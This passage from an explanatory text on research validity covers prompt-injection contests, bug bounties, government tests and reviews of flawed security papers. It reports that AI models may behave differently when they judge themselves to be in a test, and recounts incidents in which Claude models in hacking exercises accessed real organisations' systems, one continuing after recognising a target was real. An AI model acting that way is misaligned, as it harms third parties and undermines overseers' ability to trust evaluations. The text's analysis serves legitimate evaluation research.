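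An average over attempts can also hide how widely a model fails. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the main results. The paper also gives a rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, although a small number of skilled people made many similar attempts.

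The organisers kept some control by hiding the models' names and giving each participant a randomly ordered list. Most models had between 130 and 160 participants. These conditions make the comparison between models more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

The organisers describe those rates as an upper bound, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, information a real attacker usually wouldn't have. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled criminal could do better than the average even with less information. The organisers also advise against reading the figures as measures of security in real use.

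Success criteria also differ between contests. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest that counted an attack as successful only if the assistant also completed the user's task, a stricter rule than they applied to their automated attacks.

### Bounties, government tests and production records

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses in its product. Other sources of evidence from outside the laboratory make different compromises:

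| Source of evidence | What it adds in realism | What researchers can't control or know |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Varied and inventive human attackers | Who takes part, and how much effort each model receives |
| Bug bounty | Attacks on the live product, with its other defences | How many attempts failed, and which weaknesses people kept for themselves |
| Government test | Testers who don't sell the product | Whether the version supplied matches the one users get |
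| Developer's production records | Real attackers and ordinary users | Attacks that nobody noticed, and results the developer chose not to publish |

Bounties are good at finding weaknesses but can't produce a success rate, because the number of attempts is unknown. Ten reports in a month could come from 100 attempts or 100,000. If the number of reports falls, the product may have improved, or the rewards may have become less attractive. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bounties mainly as a way for academics to get access to commercial systems and the people who run them.

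Government testers such as CAISI can design a proper experiment if they run the system themselves, but their tests then normally lack the account bans and real users of a deployed product.

Production records cover the population a company cares about, but the company sees only the events its monitoring detects. If 1,000 injections reach users and 100 succeed, but monitoring detects only 50 of those successes, the records would suggest a success rate of 5% instead of the true 10%. Planting a known number of test attacks in the live system would help, because the company could measure the share its monitoring missed.

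The developer's interest affects all four sources. Several AI companies sponsored the two contests, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Automatic judging and hidden model names limit the companies' influence on the results. Independent researchers can use the published test environment but can't fully recheck the analysis, because only the British and American government institutes received the full set of attacks.

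### Testing a different configuration from the released one

A developer may test one version of a system and release another. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company runs some tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, to find out what the underlying model can do. The models in the three incidents still had their safety training, but Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without it.

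A test without safeguards can estimate what someone could do after bypassing them, but it overstates what an ordinary user could do with the released product. A test with safeguards can understate the model's abilities, because a refusal or a blocked answer doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents, but its account includes no test of this claim.

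Test settings can also differ from deployment settings because researchers want a fair comparison between models. In the contest with 464 participants, the organisers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, since some models didn't have it. Users often leave it on. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. They tested this on only one model, so the contest can't show whether reasoning would have changed the ranking.

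A small adjustment to the email filter could matter just as much. If customers complain about lost messages and the company raises the score at which the filter blocks mail, the 4% figure no longer applies to the product, and the researchers would need to rerun the test with the new threshold.

### When a model treats a test differently

Language models add a problem that traffic signs don't have. A model may pick up signs that it is in a test and behave differently because of them. Let a be the share of runs in which a model treats its situation as a test, r₁ the rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and r₂ the rate in the others. Then

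overall rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of the runs it treats as tests and 10% of the runs it does not. If it treats 80% of laboratory runs as tests, researchers will measure a rate of 3.6%. If it treats only 10% of real tasks as tests, the rate in deployment will be 9.2%. More laboratory runs would make the 3.6% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.2%.

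The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved the opposite mistake. Three Claude models were doing exercises in which they had to break into fictional computer systems, and some of the systems they reached were real. The models' written reasoning shows how each handled the evidence:

- Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop on that basis in any of the four.
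- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems, in 2026, looked staged.
- An unreleased research model also began by treating its targets as simulated, but it stopped when it concluded that one was real.

The newest model behaved best, which could mean that later models handle such situations better. But Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The three models faced different exercises and different clues, and two of them had only one run each. Their written reasoning is also an incomplete record, since a model's behaviour may depend on clues it never mentions. The six runs show that a model can misjudge whether its surroundings are real, but not how often this happens or how much it changes test scores.

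A controlled experiment could measure part of this effect. Researchers could give a model the same task many times in a sealed environment, choosing at random each time whether to describe the systems as simulated or real. The difference in behaviour between the two conditions would be the effect of the description. This would understate the effect of real use if the model often disbelieved the description.

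### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions.

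The instructions in each exercise told the model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew this, so the experiment ran under different conditions from those it specified.

The open connection is a fault of internal validity because it is a rival explanation for what the models did. It is like a drug trial in which patients are given the wrong tablets and the result is recorded under the intended drug's name. A reader who believed that the environment was sealed might conclude that the models had broken out of it, when nothing was blocking them. The open connection also affects what the test measures, since a model that spends its time on outside systems isn't attempting the exercise the researchers wanted to score.

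Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500 overall. To estimate the risk from an open connection, researchers would need to know how many of the runs had one, and Anthropic doesn't give that number.

The title of PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) emphasises the models' actions, whereas Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, but says Mythos 5 went further than it should have. Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret the incidents. It was arranging for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, to review all the transcripts.

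The incidents also show that realism can conflict with safety. Test designers add realistic details so that models behave as they would in real use. The same details make it harder for a model to notice that it has left the test, so a containment failure can do more damage. Internet access would make some tests even more realistic, and Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of when that is worth the risk.

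Some precautions barely reduce an experiment's realism. Anthropic says that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped, and that clear instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented the incidents. The email researchers can also test their setup before the first injection by having the assistant send a harmless message to an outside address they control. If it arrives, the test environment isn't sealed, and a successful attack could send a real invoice to a stranger.

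## How often published studies have these faults

Researchers found most of the faults described so far by rerunning a particular experiment, often after suspecting a problem. Cases picked this way can't show how common the faults are. Three teams have tried to find out by reading dozens of published papers and recording the same details about each.

### Three reviews of published papers

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences. Each paper applies machine learning to a security task, such as detecting malware or online scams. The team listed ten faults, and two reviewers independently checked each paper for them. A third reviewer helped settle disputes, and when in doubt the team chose the milder rating.

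Every paper reviewed had at least three of the ten faults. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem well, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping (leakage) in 73%. Unsuitable performance measures, laboratory-only tests and inadequate threat models each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the faults the reviewers found in them.

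Evertz and colleagues searched eight security and software-engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and found 72 security papers in which a language model was essential to the method. Thirty-eight of them study the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding flaws in code. Fifteen reviewers checked the papers against a list of nine faults, with two reviewers assigned to each paper.

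Each of the 72 papers had at least one of the nine faults, and the papers discussed 15.7% of the faults found. The most common fault was failing to identify the model precisely. It affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part, or 62 papers in total, and none of them mentioned it. The finding that every paper had a fault therefore depends heavily on this one. The rule for it was strict, since a single missing detail, such as the quantisation level, was enough.

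Apruzzese and colleagues read 88 papers from 2019 to 2021, taken from the same four security conferences that Arp's team used. All 88 are about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. The team counted the researchers' choices, not their mistakes:

- 89% of the papers tested only neural networks.
- 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.
- About 80% attacked models that the researchers had built themselves, using private data or standard benchmarks.
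- None attacked a deployed system that hides its decisions from the attacker, as Facebook's spam defences do.

Apruzzese and colleagues consider each of these papers correct on its own, and experiments on photographs are legitimate. But the 88 papers mostly attack home-made image classifiers, so a company that wants to know how attackers would get past its phishing detector will learn little from them.

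### Sorting the faults

Together, Arp's and Evertz's teams list 16 different faults. Wrong labels, leaked data and misleading cues appear on both lists. The table sorts the faults by kind of validity, which neither team did, and gives a short reason in each cell. The first ten faults are from Arp's list, and the last six appear only on Evertz's.

| Fault | Internal | External | Construct | Statistical conclusion |
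|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The two classes come from different sources | The data differ from those in real use | | |
| Wrong labels | Errors are more common in one condition | | The labels don't match what they claim to record | |
| Leaked data | The model has seen the answers | | | |
| Misleading cues | A cue explains the score | The cue is absent elsewhere | | |
| Settings tuned on test data | The test data shaped the system | | | The best of many results is partly luck |
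| Poor baseline | There is no fair comparison | | | |
| Unsuitable performance measure | | | A high score doesn't mean a useful detector | |
| Base-rate fallacy | | Attacks are rarer in use than in the test | Readers take a low false-positive rate to mean few false alarms | |
| Laboratory-only test | | Real conditions differ | | |
| Inadequate threat model | The tested attack was too weak | Later attacks are of another kind | | |
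| Poisoned training data | Planted examples affect the result | | | |
| Training on generated text | | Generated text differs from real text | | |
| Truncated input | | | The score depends on how much text fitted | |
| One fixed prompt | The wording suits one model better than another | Other wordings give other results | | |
| Claims about untested models | | Other models behave differently | | |
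| Unidentified model | The two conditions may use different versions | Nobody knows which model the result describes | | |

Half of the faults can threaten both internal and external validity. Sampling bias, for example, threatened internal validity in the app-market experiment because the source of the apps explained part of the detector's score. It would threaten only external validity if all the apps came from one market and the detector's users got theirs from another.

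The last column is almost empty. Neither list includes missing confidence intervals, too few runs or clustered test cases, so these reviews don't show how common these problems are.

### From a fault to a wrong result

A fault can make almost no difference to a study's results. Tuning on the test images, which is on Arp's list, changed the robust error that Rice and colleagues measured by only 0.2 percentage points. Reporting a model only as "GPT-4", without its version, can matter much more. In one of Evertz's experiments, the share of hateful posts that a detector caught ranged from 41% to 82% across three versions of GPT-4.

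Some faults may even make a system look worse than it is. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and software often cuts off the rest. Evertz and colleagues found that in three collections of program code, between 42% and 65% of the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or fewer. If the dangerous line is cut off, the model can't detect it, so its score may understate how well it would perform with the whole function.

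If the email company published its result without naming the model version, reviewers using Evertz's rules would record a fault whether or not the provider had updated the model between the two runs. The 36-point fall would be in doubt only if the provider had updated the model, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had.

Both teams ran experiments to show how much damage some faults can do, but they chose the cases as illustrations. To estimate how many published conclusions are wrong, someone would have to take a random sample of the papers, fix the faults and rerun the experiments.

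### How the scoring affects the count

The reviewers decided what counted as a fault and how finely to divide the list. Arp and colleagues describe tuning settings on test data as a special case of data snooping but list the two separately. A paper with only that problem could therefore be counted as having two faults, which makes "at least three of ten" a little less striking.

The teams also treated missing information differently. If a paper didn't explain how its researchers had divided their data, Arp's reviewers marked the point as unclear and did not count it. Evertz's reviewers could mark a fault as "likely present" on strong indirect evidence, for example if the test data had been online before the model's training cut-off. They counted leakage in 47 of the 72 papers (65%), but 27 of these were only likely cases. Excluding those leaves 20 papers (28%).

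The lower figure probably misses some real leaks, since developers rarely disclose their training data. But the higher figure may include papers with no leak, since Evertz and colleagues searched models for traces of PrimeVul and found none, even though it is a public dataset of the kind that raises suspicion of leakage. Elsewhere in the same paper, they report leakage in 57% of papers but don't explain the difference.

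Reviewers also disagree. Evertz and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between reviewers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa averaged 0.55 over the nine faults. It was 0.69 for whether a paper identified its model, but only 0.28 for leakage and 0.27 for claims about untested models. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.28 means they agreed in 64% of cases. The reviewers settled most differences by talking, and only 25 of 648 ratings went to a larger group. Another pair of reviewers might have settled them differently, so the figures for leakage and for claims about untested models are among the least certain.

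Arp's reviewers scored 0.832 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. They had met regularly and revised their definitions twice, redoing the finished reviews each time, which should raise agreement. Outsiders using the same written definitions might agree less often.

Leakage affected 73% of the papers Arp's team reviewed and 65% of those Evertz's team reviewed. The teams applied different rules to different kinds of paper, so the drop isn't evidence of progress over time.

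### What the papers' authors thought

Arp and colleagues sought the opinions of 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed. The 49 who replied represented 13 of the 30 papers and agreed, on average, with 63% of the findings. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the faults. They accepted 2.77 faults on average, whereas the reviewers had found at least three in every paper.

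It is hard to say who is right about the remaining 37%. The reviewers used only the papers and the code and data published with them, while the authors knew what they had done. An author may have kept the test data separate without mentioning it. Authors also have a reason to defend their work, and those who found the criticism unfair may have been less likely to answer.

The authors more readily saw faults in the field as a whole. Ninety-two per cent said that laboratory-only tests were frequent in security papers, and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy. The reviewers had found that fallacy fully present in only 10% of the papers. The authors' percentages correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13, so they appear to count papers rather than individual authors, and one different answer would change either figure by almost eight points.

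Respondents agreed less on which faults researchers could easily avoid. For both unsuitable performance measures and settings tuned on test data, 62% thought the fault was easy to avoid. For data snooping, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed, and Arp and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers don't share a clear definition of it.

### How papers describe their own weaknesses

Many papers include a passage on "threats to validity", in which researchers list the weaknesses of their own study. Researchers don't use the labels "internal" and "external" consistently enough for a reviewer to save time by counting the threats of each kind in these passages. For example, *SecMLOps* lists the risk that real attackers will do better than the tested ones as an internal threat, while *Attack as Defense* lists it as an external one.

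The label also doesn't show whether the researchers did anything about the problem. *Attack as Defense* describes attacks built to target its detector and reports that their success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 0%. That result required adversarial training as well as the detector, so it isn't evidence for the detector alone. Still, a reader learns more from it about the danger from informed attackers than from the word "external".

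Descriptions of attackers vary just as much. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper in which a white-box attacker knows the training data, another in which it doesn't, and a third that calls almost the same attacker "gray-box". Two success rates against "white-box attackers" may therefore belong to different threat models. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop these terms. Researchers would instead state, for each part of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, whether the attacker can read or change that part, and what output the attacker sees.

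### Reporting rules and their effect

Evertz and colleagues turned their list into recommendations. Besides the exact model details, they ask researchers to:

- have several people check a sample of any labels that a language model produced, and report how often they agreed;
- find out whether the test answers were online before the model's training cut-off;
- report what share of the inputs was too long for the model;
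- explain how they wrote their prompts, and test other wordings;
- limit their claims to the models they tested, unless they tested a varied and representative set.

Evertz and colleagues don't intend this as a fixed checklist, and they keep an updated version online. Some of the missing information is outside researchers' control. Evertz and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to help, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose more about their training data.

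Companies often can't publish their data or code. In such cases, Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing the system well enough for others to rebuild it, also testing it on a similar public dataset, and releasing or at least describing the attacks found in the private data. They also want conferences to lift page limits for these technical details, since researchers under a strict limit may cut what a reader needs to judge the experiment.

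There is some evidence that research habits can change. About a quarter of the 2019 papers in Apruzzese's sample had public code, compared with about 65% of the 2021 papers. The count doesn't show what caused the increase, and a new rule is only one possible reason. Progress with adaptive attacks has been less encouraging. Researchers adopted this recommended test but didn't always make it strong enough, as Tramèr and colleagues found with 13 image defences.

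Reporting rules also make it easier to lower the number of recorded faults than to improve the experiments. Arp's reviewers did not count a fault if the researchers had narrowed their claims to allow for it. The email company could avoid one of Evertz's faults by adding that its result applies only to the assistant it tested. This would make the claim more accurate, but customers with another assistant would learn nothing new. A fair test of whether rules improve research would have reviewers apply the same list of faults to papers from before and after the rules, without seeing the dates. It would also count papers whose experiments changed separately from those that only added a caveat.
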